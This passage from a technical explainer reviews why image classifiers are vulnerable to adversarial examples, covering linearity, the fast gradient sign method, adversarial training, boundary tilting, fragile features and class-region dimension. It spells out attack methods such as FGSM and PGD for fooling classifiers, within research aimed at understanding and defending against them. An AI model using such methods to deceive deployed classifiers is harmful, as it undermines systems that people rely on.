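A network's scores change continuously with its input when the network is a chain of weighted sums and ReLUs, because each of these functions is continuous and so is any chain of them. Szegedy and colleagues called such networks discontinuous, but only the label jumps, as it does at any decision boundary.

The experiments show that the scores are steep compared with the distances between pictures. If a margin of 10 falls to zero over 2.5 units, its average slope is 4. Unrelated photographs are about 123 units apart, and a slope of 4 over that whole distance would change the margin by nearly 500.

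Comparing ordinary photographs can hide this steepness. Zou and colleagues took a million random pairs of ImageNet pictures and, for each pair, divided the distance between the pictures' features by the distance between the pictures themselves. The largest ratio was 0.0073, about 1/200 of the steepest slope they had measured at a single photograph. They could reach the steepest slopes only with tiny steps in particular directions.

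Szegedy and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples can never occur with smooth classifiers "by their definition". This is true if "smooth" means that the margin changes too slowly to disappear within the given distance, but not if it means continuous or free of curvature. Three of their own MNIST classifiers were linear, so their scores had no jumps or bends, and they still had adversarial examples.

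### Were there really pockets?

Networks classified test pictures accurately, which seemed hard to reconcile with wrong answers so close to every one of those pictures. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but "dense", like the rational numbers. There is a rational number as close as you like to any point on the number line, but a point chosen at random has zero probability of being one. In the same way, adversarial examples could be near every picture without turning up in a test set. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how often such examples occur.

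Taken literally, the comparison can't be right for a continuous network. If the wrong class has a strictly higher score at some point, it also has a higher score throughout a small ball around that point. The ball has nonzero volume, so a random point has some chance of landing in it. A correctly classified picture with a positive margin also has a small ball around it that contains no errors. The comparison could still be loosely true if many small regions of wrong answers are scattered around each picture.

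Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested whether adversarial images lie in tiny pockets of input space in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to each image 100 times and recorded the new labels. If the pockets were tiny, a little noise should have restored the correct labels. Many images kept a wrong label, and for photographs the noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial change before all of them regained the correct label.

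The original pictures were even more stable, which isn't surprising because the search is for a point just past the boundary. The shape of the scores may also contribute. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found curvature about ten times as high at adversarial examples as at the original pictures.

The network may give wrong answers in a great many regions. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single changes that, when added to each of more than 100 photographs, gave each one a different label chosen in advance. The paper uses this result and a simple model to estimate that every picture is surrounded by something like 10¹⁰⁰ separate regions where the network gives a confident answer. The estimate is very rough, but even with that many regions, each could be wide enough for a wrongly labelled image to be surrounded by others that are also wrongly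 labelled.

The transfer results are also evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Networks trained on different digits would be unlikely to have pockets in the same places, and lengthening a change should have moved the image out of the pocket. Instead, the lengthened changes fooled more networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), two of whom had worked on the original paper, rejected its comparison of adversarial examples to the rational numbers. They followed a straight line away from a digit and found wrong answers along a wide, continuous stretch, which they attributed to networks behaving too much like linear functions.

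## How can many tiny pixel changes add up to a different answer?

A neural network computes its scores largely by adding up numbers, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is enough to make it vulnerable to small pixel changes. A change that is negligible in each pixel can have a large effect when the network sums it over all the pixels. Their argument starts with the simplest kind of classifier, which computes one weighted sum.

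### A sum with 150,528 terms

Let the score be

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are pixel values, the w's are weights learned in training and b is a constant. The classifier answers "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker may move each pixel value by at most ε. Moving xᵢ by ε moves the score by ε|wᵢ|, up or down. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. All the contributions then point the same way, and their total is

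ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

If the direction of each pixel change is instead chosen by coin toss, the individual contributions are just as large but mostly cancel. The total typically has size ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which is roughly εm√n when the weights have similar sizes.

For a 224 × 224 colour picture, n is 150,528. Suppose that m is 0.001 and ε is 0.007, a little under two steps on the 256-step scale. One pixel value can then move the score by only about 0.000007. All of them together move it by 1.05 if their signs match the weights, and by about 0.003 if their signs are random. The ratio between the two is √n, or 388, when all the weights are the same size. (For weights that follow a bell curve, it is about 310.)

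The L∞ norm of this change is 0.007 however many pixels the picture has, but its effect on the sum grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore a change that is smaller than this at every pixel. A linear classifier can't ignore it, because its output depends only on the pattern that lines up with its weights, however faint that pattern is next to everything else in the picture. They call this "accidental steganography".

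### Spread-out and concentrated weights

How far is a picture from the boundary of such a classifier? Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derive the answer for every p-norm. The two cases that matter here are:

- L∞ distance = |s| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)
- L2 distance = |s| / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The largest score change an L∞ budget allows is therefore the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. For an L2 budget, it is the budget times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. These two multipliers are the Lipschitz constants of the score under the two norms. With 150,528 weights of 0.001, they are about 150.5 and 0.388, so a picture with a score of 1 is 0.0066 from the boundary in the L∞ norm and 2.6 in the L2 norm. The L2 distance happens to be close to the 2.5 units estimated earlier for the attacks on AlexNet.

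A classifier could instead put a weight of 0.388 on one pixel value and ignore the rest. Its weight vector would have the same Euclidean length, so the L2 distance would still be 2.6. But its absolute weights would add up to only 0.388 instead of 150.5, so the L∞ distance would also be 2.6. No attack could succeed, because a pixel value can't move by more than 1. For a fixed Euclidean length, spreading the weights over many pixels greatly reduces the L∞ distance without changing the L2 distance.

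### Straight and steep

Szegedy and colleagues called networks discontinuous, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. The two descriptions are compatible because a linear function can still be steep. For example, the score with 150,528 equal weights is linear, but it rises by 150 per unit of L∞ distance.

### The fast gradient sign method

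Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers keep deep networks close to linear, though not as simple as a single weighted sum, because linear functions are easier to train. A ReLU passes positive values on unchanged. Even S-shaped units, which flatten out at both ends, operate mostly in their nearly straight middle part after careful tuning.

If a network is roughly linear around a picture, the gradient plays the role of the weights, and a single formula gives the attack:

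x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss, ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero). This formula, called the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It uses one gradient, whereas the search used by Szegedy and colleagues needed many. For a linear classifier with two classes, it raises the loss as much as possible when no pixel value may change by more than ε.

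Goodfellow and colleagues used the method to change GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet photograph. They moved each value by 0.007, which is one step of an 8-bit file in that network's units. They also attacked smaller classifiers, with ε = 0.25 for MNIST and ε = 0.1 for a rescaled version of CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear, 3s against 7s only | 99% | not given |
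| MNIST, softmax (linear scores for ten digits) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the network consists of linear pieces. The maxout network tested was almost as easy to fool as the purely linear classifiers, which the linear explanation predicts.

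The MNIST budget of 0.25 is large. It equals 64 steps on the 256-step scale, and its L2 size is up to 7, about four times that of the smallest changes Szegedy and colleagues had found for their digit networks. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digits. The budget is not far below the 0.3 at which Tramèr and colleagues could turn some digits into others. The fast gradient sign method isn't designed to do that, though, and the pattern it added to the 3s and 7s looked nothing like either digit.

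### Wide regions and shared directions

The linear explanation predicts that adversarial examples should fill wide regions, because a change only has to point broadly along the gradient and be long enough. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture of a handwritten 4 forwards and backwards along its attack direction and recorded all ten of the network's scores. The scores followed straight lines with occasional corners. The network answered "4" only in a narrow range around the original picture and gave wrong answers over a wide stretch beyond it, which fits the prediction.

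The explanation also accounts for transfer, since one change will fool two networks if their gradients point in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both got an attacked digit wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Unrelated mistakes would agree about 11% of the time, since there are nine wrong digits. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks hardly helped, as an attack on just one of them still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%.

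Photograph classifiers seem to have less in common. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested three ImageNet networks with changes that were at most slightly visible, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% when the attack was made for the network being tested, but stayed between 40% and 60%, even in the worst case, when it was made for another network.

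The RBF network in the table was the main exception to the linear pattern. An RBF (radial basis function) unit responds strongly only to pictures close to a stored centre, and the network can give a low probability to all ten digits at once. The attack still produced wrong answers for more than half the digits, but the network's average confidence in those answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. On pure noise, it never gave any digit more than 50% confidence, while the maxout network did 98.35% of the time.

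However, an RBF unit's response depends on pixel distance, so it responds weakly to a shifted digit. Goodfellow and colleagues note that such units generalize poorly. When they tried to build deep networks with enough of this behaviour to resist attacks, the networks couldn't fit their training data.

### Is a network really linear near a picture?

Luo and colleagues ran an early test of whether networks respond linearly to perturbations. If a network were linear everywhere, the change in score from adding a perturbation to a picture would equal the score of the perturbation alone, apart from a constant. They fed the networks perturbations without the pictures and found no such relationship. Close to the picture, however, the score changed almost linearly along the attack direction, out to about twice the distance needed to fool the network. Further out, the score changed more slowly as more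 ReLUs switched off.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) ran a stricter test in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the whole network is exactly one weighted sum, so pixel space divides into regions, each with its own set of weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region into another. They ran it on lines from test pictures to the versions produced by the fast gradient sign method.

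The lines from pictures to their adversarial versions crossed many of the regions within which the network is linear. If the linear explanation were literally true, each picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. These lines also crossed more regions than lines in random directions did. In one set of ordinary networks, the median excess was 36% per unit of distance, though for a quarter of the pictures there was no excess.

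Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the explanation doesn't require the path to be exactly linear, since the weights could differ only slightly between regions. So they compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradient in each region along the path, and found an average difference of over 250%. If they compared gradients of the loss, the scores may be closer to linear than this figure suggests, because the loss gradient is small while a network is confident and grows as its confidence falls, even if the scores are perfectly linear.

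These results refute the literal version of the explanation and show that the slope at a picture can be a poor guide to the slope nearby. They are weaker evidence against the idea that small changes add up, because the network is still a weighted sum within each region, and the total change in a score is the sum of the changes across the regions. The attack keeps working as long as the signs chosen at the start agree with the later gradients more often than not. If they agree for only 60% of the pixel values and the other 40% push the score the wrong way, the change in the score in the worked example falls from 1.05 to 0.21, which is still 78 times the effect of random signs.

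### Training against the attack

The fast gradient sign method made it possible to do adversarial training with little computation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a loss that gave equal weight to the original digits and to adversarial versions, which they recomputed as the network changed. Its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but when it was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

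Training on random noise of the same size did almost nothing to protect the network from attack. Moving each pixel value up or down by ε at random left the error under attack at 86.2%, and noise spread evenly between −ε and ε left it at 90.4%. This is because random changes barely move the score, as the √n comparison shows, so the network is rarely trained on a damaging one.

A linear classifier can't learn to resist in this way. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the attack cuts every margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training can shrink the weights, but that shrinks the margins too. The output of a network with a hidden layer can in principle be flat near the training pictures and steep between them.

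The 17.9% figure applies only to a single-step attack. If a network were exactly linear, a second step would gain nothing, because the first would already have moved every pixel to its limit in the best direction. When the gradient changes direction as the pixels change, an attack works better if it takes small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the standard attack, does this and moves the picture back within the limit whenever a step goes past it.

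Durgule (2026, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*) followed such attacks step by step on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pictures of clothing. With ordinary training, the network classified 91.6% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Under a 20-step attack with ε = 0.1, it got none of the 10,000 right. Failures were concentrated at the first step, so one gradient was often enough to change the answer. After adversarial training with the same ε, accuracy under attack was 73%, and the failures were spread over many steps. A single-step test would have missed the later failures and made this network look more robust than it was.

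Durgule also measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next, on a scale where 1 means no turning and 0 means a right angle. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for one trained with ε = 0.2. The second network was far more robust to the larger budget, with 68% accuracy against 8%, even though its gradient turned much more. So a steady gradient is not a sign of robustness, at least in these two small networks.

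### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

The √n comparison assumes a flat boundary, and random noise offers another way to test that assumption. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the √n rule for linear classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues tested their version of the rule, which covers nearly flat boundaries, on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They limited an attacker to a random selection of directions, between a hundredth and a quarter of the total, and measured the smallest change that altered the network's answer. The average was within 10% of the prediction in every case, and within 4% for the two ImageNet networks.

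In one demonstration, the attacker could change a photograph only by adding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", in various sizes and positions. A combination of these copies was invisible in the photograph but made a network answer "pineapple".

Franceschi and colleagues found a similar gap for noise with an L∞ limit. For a linear classifier, random noise must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of roughly the sum of the absolute weights divided by the weights' Euclidean length. This factor is 388 for equal weights and 1 for the classifier that uses a single pixel. Their estimate for typical weights also closely fitted VGG-19, an ImageNet network. The gap explains why coarse rounding rarely changes the label, since rounding errors are large but have no particular relation to the gradient. Most photographs kept their label when the researchers stored them with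 only 3 bits, or eight levels, although they looked visibly worse.

For noise in one random direction, the proof for curved boundaries requires every ball that fits against the boundary to have a radius more than 750,000 times the picture's distance from the boundary. The noise moves the picture about 388 times as far as the shortest attack does, almost parallel to the boundary, so even a slight bend could matter. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Fawzi and colleagues drew the boundary in slices of pixel space that contained the shortest attack and one random direction, but didn't measure its curvature in all dimensions. In those slices, the boundary was nearly straight except where the boundaries of different classes met.

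*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows several other slices near a picture, some with a flat boundary and some with a strongly curved one. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature directly and found it much larger along attack directions than along random ones. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the boundary departs slightly from flat at the scale of standard attacks, and suggests that attackers exploit this to find the weakest directions. This curvature is consistent with the extra crossings that Sotoudeh and Thakur found. A random direction has almost no component along the few curved directions, so a flat boundary can fit the results of random-noise experiments very well even when the real boundary curves along attack directions.

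Paiton and colleagues' 2026 measurements are also the most direct test of whether wrong answers fill wide regions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions. With ordinary training, an L2 change of 0.5 reached the boundary along each of the first ten directions for every picture. Along random mixtures of the directions, the boundary was usually only slightly further away, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. The measurements exclude mixtures that left the valid pixel range before reaching the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues had shown a wide stretch of wrong answers along one line, and these results extend that finding to dozens of dimensions.

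Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise found up to five times fewer linear regions along a line in networks trained to resist attacks. The more robust networks in both studies were closer to linear than the ordinary ones, so it is misleading to explain vulnerability as too much linearity. The robust networks' advantage is better described as a gentler slope relative to the margin.

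### More pixels are not enough

Under the formula εmn, adding pixels eventually makes a linear classifier vulnerable only if the weights don't shrink as the number of pixels grows. In the earlier example of average brightness, each weight is 1/n, so changing every value by ε moves the score by only ε at any picture size.

The margin can also grow with the number of pixels. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes pictures whose left half is random static and whose right half is either all black or all white. A linear classifier can tell them apart by adding up the pixel values in the right half, with its boundary at mid-grey. To cross the boundary, an attacker limited by the L∞ norm must change every pixel in the right half by 0.5, and people would also see the result as halfway between the two classes. Adding pixels increases the attacker's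 total effect and the margin at the same rate. Linearity and high dimension alone therefore can't explain why the margins of photograph classifiers are so small compared with εmn.

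## What else explains why a wrong class lies so close?

An attacker can reach a nearby boundary with a faint pattern because many small pixel changes add up, but this doesn't explain why the boundary is nearby. Other explanations concern where training puts the boundary relative to the images.

### A boundary at a slant

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, confirmed on handwritten digits that extra pixels alone need not make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 51 times as many, and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of ordinary test digits. Raising that to 99% took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones, which is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel for both sizes.

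These changes were easy to see and looked roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The changes that fool GoogLeNet are far fainter and look like random noise. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the linear explanation was incomplete.

Their own explanation is easiest to see on a sheet of paper with cats on the left half and dogs on the right. An upright blade and a blade lying almost flat can both cut along the line between them, so they sort every point on the paper in the same way. But a point 10 cm from the line is 10 cm from the upright blade and only 0.9 cm from a blade at 5° to the paper, because the shortest route to the tilted blade leaves the paper.

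Real images play the part of the paper, since there are many directions in pixel space in which they hardly vary. The boundary can lean in those directions at almost no cost in accuracy. Let δ be the angle between a linear classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average pictures of the two classes. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, its L2 distance from each of them is

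½ × (distance between the averages) × cos δ.

Tanay and Griffin give an example with bell-shaped data whose variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If the class averages differ only in the first direction, then by the formula the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to them.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the boundary's tilt to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set. They took their earlier pictures, in which the right half is black or white, and replaced 5% of them with pure static. A classifier with a suitable penalty on large weights was mostly unaffected by the static, and its tilt δ was about 3°. Without the penalty, the classifier separated every training picture, including the static, by using chance patterns. This raised δ to 87°, and faint,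 noise-like changes could then fool the classifier.

On the 3s and 7s, δ rose from 4° with a strong penalty to 83° with a weak one. By the formula, a tilt of 83° leaves the average digit about an eighth as far from the boundary as it would be with no tilt. Some of this tilt was useful, because test errors were lowest at an intermediate penalty. Tilting beyond that point fitted the training digits better but the test digits worse.

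A penalty on large weights helps only if it applies to the right representation. In one test, Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the digits to vary equally in every direction, a standard step called whitening. The classifier got 98.5% of test digits right, yet the distance from a digit to its adversarial version was around 10⁻¹⁸. Whitening had hugely magnified directions in which the digits varied only by rounding error, and the classifier relied on those directions.

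Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same overfitting. A result from Szegedy and colleagues counts against this. Overfitting depends on the particular training pictures, but their lengthened attacks raised the error of a network trained on entirely different pictures of digits to 43%.

The other difficulty is that a slanted plane allows too few short routes across it. Moving at right angles to the shortest route keeps you parallel to the plane, so you never reach it. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine planes between the correct class and its rivals, which allows at most nine short routes at right angles to one another (ignoring the limits on pixel values). Paiton and colleagues found 50 such routes around each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. They also found that the boundary curves more between a picture and its adversarial version than between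 two test pictures. If tilting is part of the answer for deep networks, the boundary must also bend around the image.

### Directions that real images never take

A simpler idea is that networks respond badly to kinds of variation they weren't trained on. Some corner pixels in MNIST are black in every training digit. A training step changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the pixel value it multiplies, so the weights attached to an always-black pixel keep their random starting values. If an attacker brightens that pixel, those random weights affect the network's output. Photographs have few pixels that are always black, but they contain very little of certain fine patterns, and the same reasoning applies to those patterns.

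Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasize that the image manifold has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. The larger this difference, the more directions lead off the manifold.

Tanay and Griffin's classifiers show that a learner can avoid this problem. The training digits didn't vary at all in about 145 directions, and the classifiers put no weight on those directions because they can't help separate the training digits. The harmful tilt was in directions where the digits varied a little.

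To test this, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) confined the attacker to realistic images in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They used generators, programs that turn a short list of numbers into a picture, and searched for small changes to the list that produced a wrong answer. Since a generator may make slightly unrealistic pictures, they also used letters drawn from known fonts with known distortions, where every result is a legitimate letter. They found adversarial examples among these realistic images too.

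Lack of training off the manifold therefore can't be the whole explanation. It may still explain most ordinary attacks, because Stutz and colleagues also found that adversarial examples leave the manifold when they aren't restricted to it. Those restricted to the manifold behaved more like ordinary test errors and became rarer as the training set grew.

### Features that work but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the class. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can then alter them with a tiny change to the image.

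For example, suppose each cat picture contains a pattern that adds 0.01 to some of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture and subtracts 0.01 from the rest, and each dog picture contains the reverse pattern. The two classes then lie 0.55 units either side of the midpoint along this direction. If pictures otherwise vary much less than that in this direction, the pattern distinguishes cats from dogs almost perfectly. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can reverse it completely.

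Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with a training set that looks mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 training picture, chose a target class at random and changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as the target. Then they relabelled the picture with the target class, so a picture that still looked just like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

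The new network got 63% of the ordinary test pictures right, when guessing would give 10%. The visible objects in its training set did not predict the labels, so it must have learned from the faint changes. In a harder version, each class always took the label of the next class, which made the visible objects misleading, but the network still got 44% right.

This is hard to explain if attacks exploit only untrained weights or accidents of one training set. Fragile patterns would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, because networks that learn the same patterns will share the same weakness.

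The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial change contains useful information. Tanay and Griffin's static pictures are a counterexample, because the classifier relied mostly on chance patterns that separated the training pictures but not new ones, and it was still easy to fool. Useful patterns and chance patterns could both make the same network easy to fool.

### How many dimensions does a class fill?

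In the newest of these explanations, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the region of pixel space a network assigns to a class extends in so many directions that it passes close to every image. Their paper, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, defines the region for a class c as every image to which the network gives c a probability above 0.9 (0.8 in the ImageNet tests).

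To sample it, they start with an image whose pixel values are each drawn at random between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that raises the log-probability of c, resetting any value that leaves the allowed range to the nearest limit, and stop when the network is confident enough. They collected up to a million samples for a class.

They then estimated the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

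dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the result is 20. The second method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which become more nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. The second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only 3.5% farther in 20 dimensions.

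| Network and pictures | Numbers per picture | Class region | Real images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

These are participation ratios. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 20 for real images. The network's value is only a lower limit because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

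CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues collected pictures that it matched strongly to a caption. For full-size pictures, a meaningless string of letters gave a region of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom". Both sets of samples looked like static. They required a match score of 0.6, but real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption, so these regions exclude most of the photographs that the captions describe.

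Because the scores are continuous, the region includes a small ball around each of its pictures. It therefore has all D dimensions in the strict sense, even in a robust network. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread over those dimensions.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues link dimension to distance with a simple model. They replace the class region with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, centred at a random point in pixel space, and ask how far it is from a random picture. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a mean square of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d directions, so each of these contributes 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the picture is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that. If R is the root mean square of its radii,

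average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where the last term is zero if R is larger than √(d/6).

For a small colour picture and d = 20, the first term is 509, which gives a distance of 22.6, about the distance between two pictures of static. For d = 3,060, the first term is only 2, which gives a distance of 1.4, and the rest of the squared distance depends on the radii. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, chosen to match the region's estimated volume, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

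A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7 units, while Paiton and colleagues reached the boundary of an ordinary network within 0.5. The model explains why a high-dimensional region is closer than a low-dimensional one, but not why adversarial examples are so close.

High dimension also doesn't guarantee that a wrong class lies close. Suppose the only real pictures are plain grey cards, with brightness between 0.1 and 0.3 for "dark" and between 0.7 and 0.9 for "light". A classifier divides them at an average brightness of 0.5. Static averages about 0.5, so brightening it modestly makes it "light". Samples made this way have a participation ratio close to 3,072, while the real cards of each class vary in only one dimension. Yet an attacker must brighten even the lightest dark card by 0.2 at every pixel, an L2 change of 11.

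### Does starting from static inflate the estimate?

The samples start as static, which varies equally in every direction. If a short step is enough to produce a high-confidence classification, the samples will still vary almost equally in every direction, and the estimate will be close to D.

A formula for the participation ratio makes it possible to check how close. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that it comes out too low when samples are few. For static, their approximation reduces to

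1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/D.

A million pictures of pure static would therefore score about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues' figures for ordinary networks are almost the same, so by this measure their samples are indistinguishable from the static they started as. Starting from photographs would probably give far lower figures, because faint changes would be enough to reach the class and the samples would still vary mainly as photographs do.

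The high estimate is at least partly real, though. The network does assign those pictures to the class, and nearly all of pixel space looks like static, so samples that resemble static are a reasonable guide to where most of the region's volume lies. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used an earlier method that didn't start from static. They took random flat slices of pixel space through training pictures and searched each slice for a picture that the network confidently put in a chosen class. In three dimensions, a random line and a random plane generally meet but two random lines generally miss, because the dimensions have to add up to at least three. By the same rule, if slices of d dimensions usually meet the class region in a pixel space of D dimensions, the region behaves as if it has at least D − d dimensions. This method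 gave over 3,000 dimensions for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

### Does lower dimension make a network robust?

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks tended to have lower-dimensional class regions that were farther from images of static. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

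In one of the most robust networks, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and some samples from them looked like the animals. This is good evidence that the measure captures something about how similar a network's classes are to human ones.

But a network with a robust accuracy of 43% had ratios between 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs, so a network can evidently be considerably robust while a class still fills almost every dimension. Fort and colleagues even found the opposite trend, in which better and more robust networks had higher-dimensional regions. They measured robustness to corrupted data instead of attacks, and a different kind of dimension, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the results make it risky to treat low dimension as good in itself.

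The correlation could also have a common cause. Adversarial training makes scores change more slowly as the pixels change. Gradient ascent must then alter static much more before the network becomes confident, which leaves less of the original static in the samples. Distance, dimension and robust accuracy would all change together, even if dimension had no effect on robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, so the comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities.

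Distances from static are less direct evidence, because the question concerns real images. Salvatore and colleagues checked the truck class and found that networks whose truck region was far from static also had it far from photographs. The search gives only upper limits on the distances. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that the fast gradient sign method works much less well away from the training data, where gradients nearly vanish, so searches that start there may overstate the distance.

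Paiton and colleagues' measurements avoid this problem because they start from test pictures. In the ordinary network, an L2 change of 0.25 crossed the boundary for 98 of the 100 pictures along the nearest direction and for 89 along the tenth. After adversarial training, a change four times as large crossed it for only 60 along the nearest direction and 19 along the tenth. The boundary was farther away, and fewer directions reached it within a short distance. This fits the idea that class regions extend in fewer directions in robust networks, but it doesn't show which change came first.

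### Which explanations can be true together?

Huang's *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the manifold, boundary and feature explanations as complementary parts of one geometry. The theory separates the question of how many images lie within a given distance of the boundary from whether a particular attack can reach it. When the perturbation budget rises by a small amount t, the share of images that become vulnerable is proportional to a power of t. That power depends on the shape of the boundary near the manifold, so two networks with the same typical distance to the boundary can lose accuracy at different rates as the budget grows.

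Boundary tilting and fragile features are compatible explanations. A fragile feature is a direction in which images vary little but the classes differ, and a boundary that relies on it has to tilt. Tanay and Griffin saw both tilt that helps on new images and tilt that doesn't in the same family of classifiers, and the relabelling experiment suggests that much of the tilt in deep networks helps. More data and better penalties should remove tilt caused by overfitting, but removing a useful fragile feature should reduce accuracy somewhat.

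If untrained weights were the main cause, attacks should depend on a network's random starting values and rarely transfer to other networks. They should also weaken under a penalty that shrinks unused weights. Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks do transfer between networks of different sizes, which is evidence against untrained weights as the main cause, although they could still contribute.

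A boundary that passes close to every image in many directions also leaves each class region spread over most of pixel space. High dimension may therefore describe the result of tilting and fragile features rather than offer a competing explanation. Salvatore and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a network can't become fully robust until its class regions are about as low-dimensional as the human ones. One test of whether dimension is a cause would be to train a network to assign low confidence to static and other unrealistic pictures, without showing it any adversarial examples. If its class regions shrank to a few dozen dimensions and faint changes to photographs still caused it to misclassify them, low dimension would not be enough for robustness. A network that resisted attacks as well as people do while its class regions still filled thousands of dimensions would refute the stronger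 claim.

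## Do networks change their answers when an image moves by one pixel?

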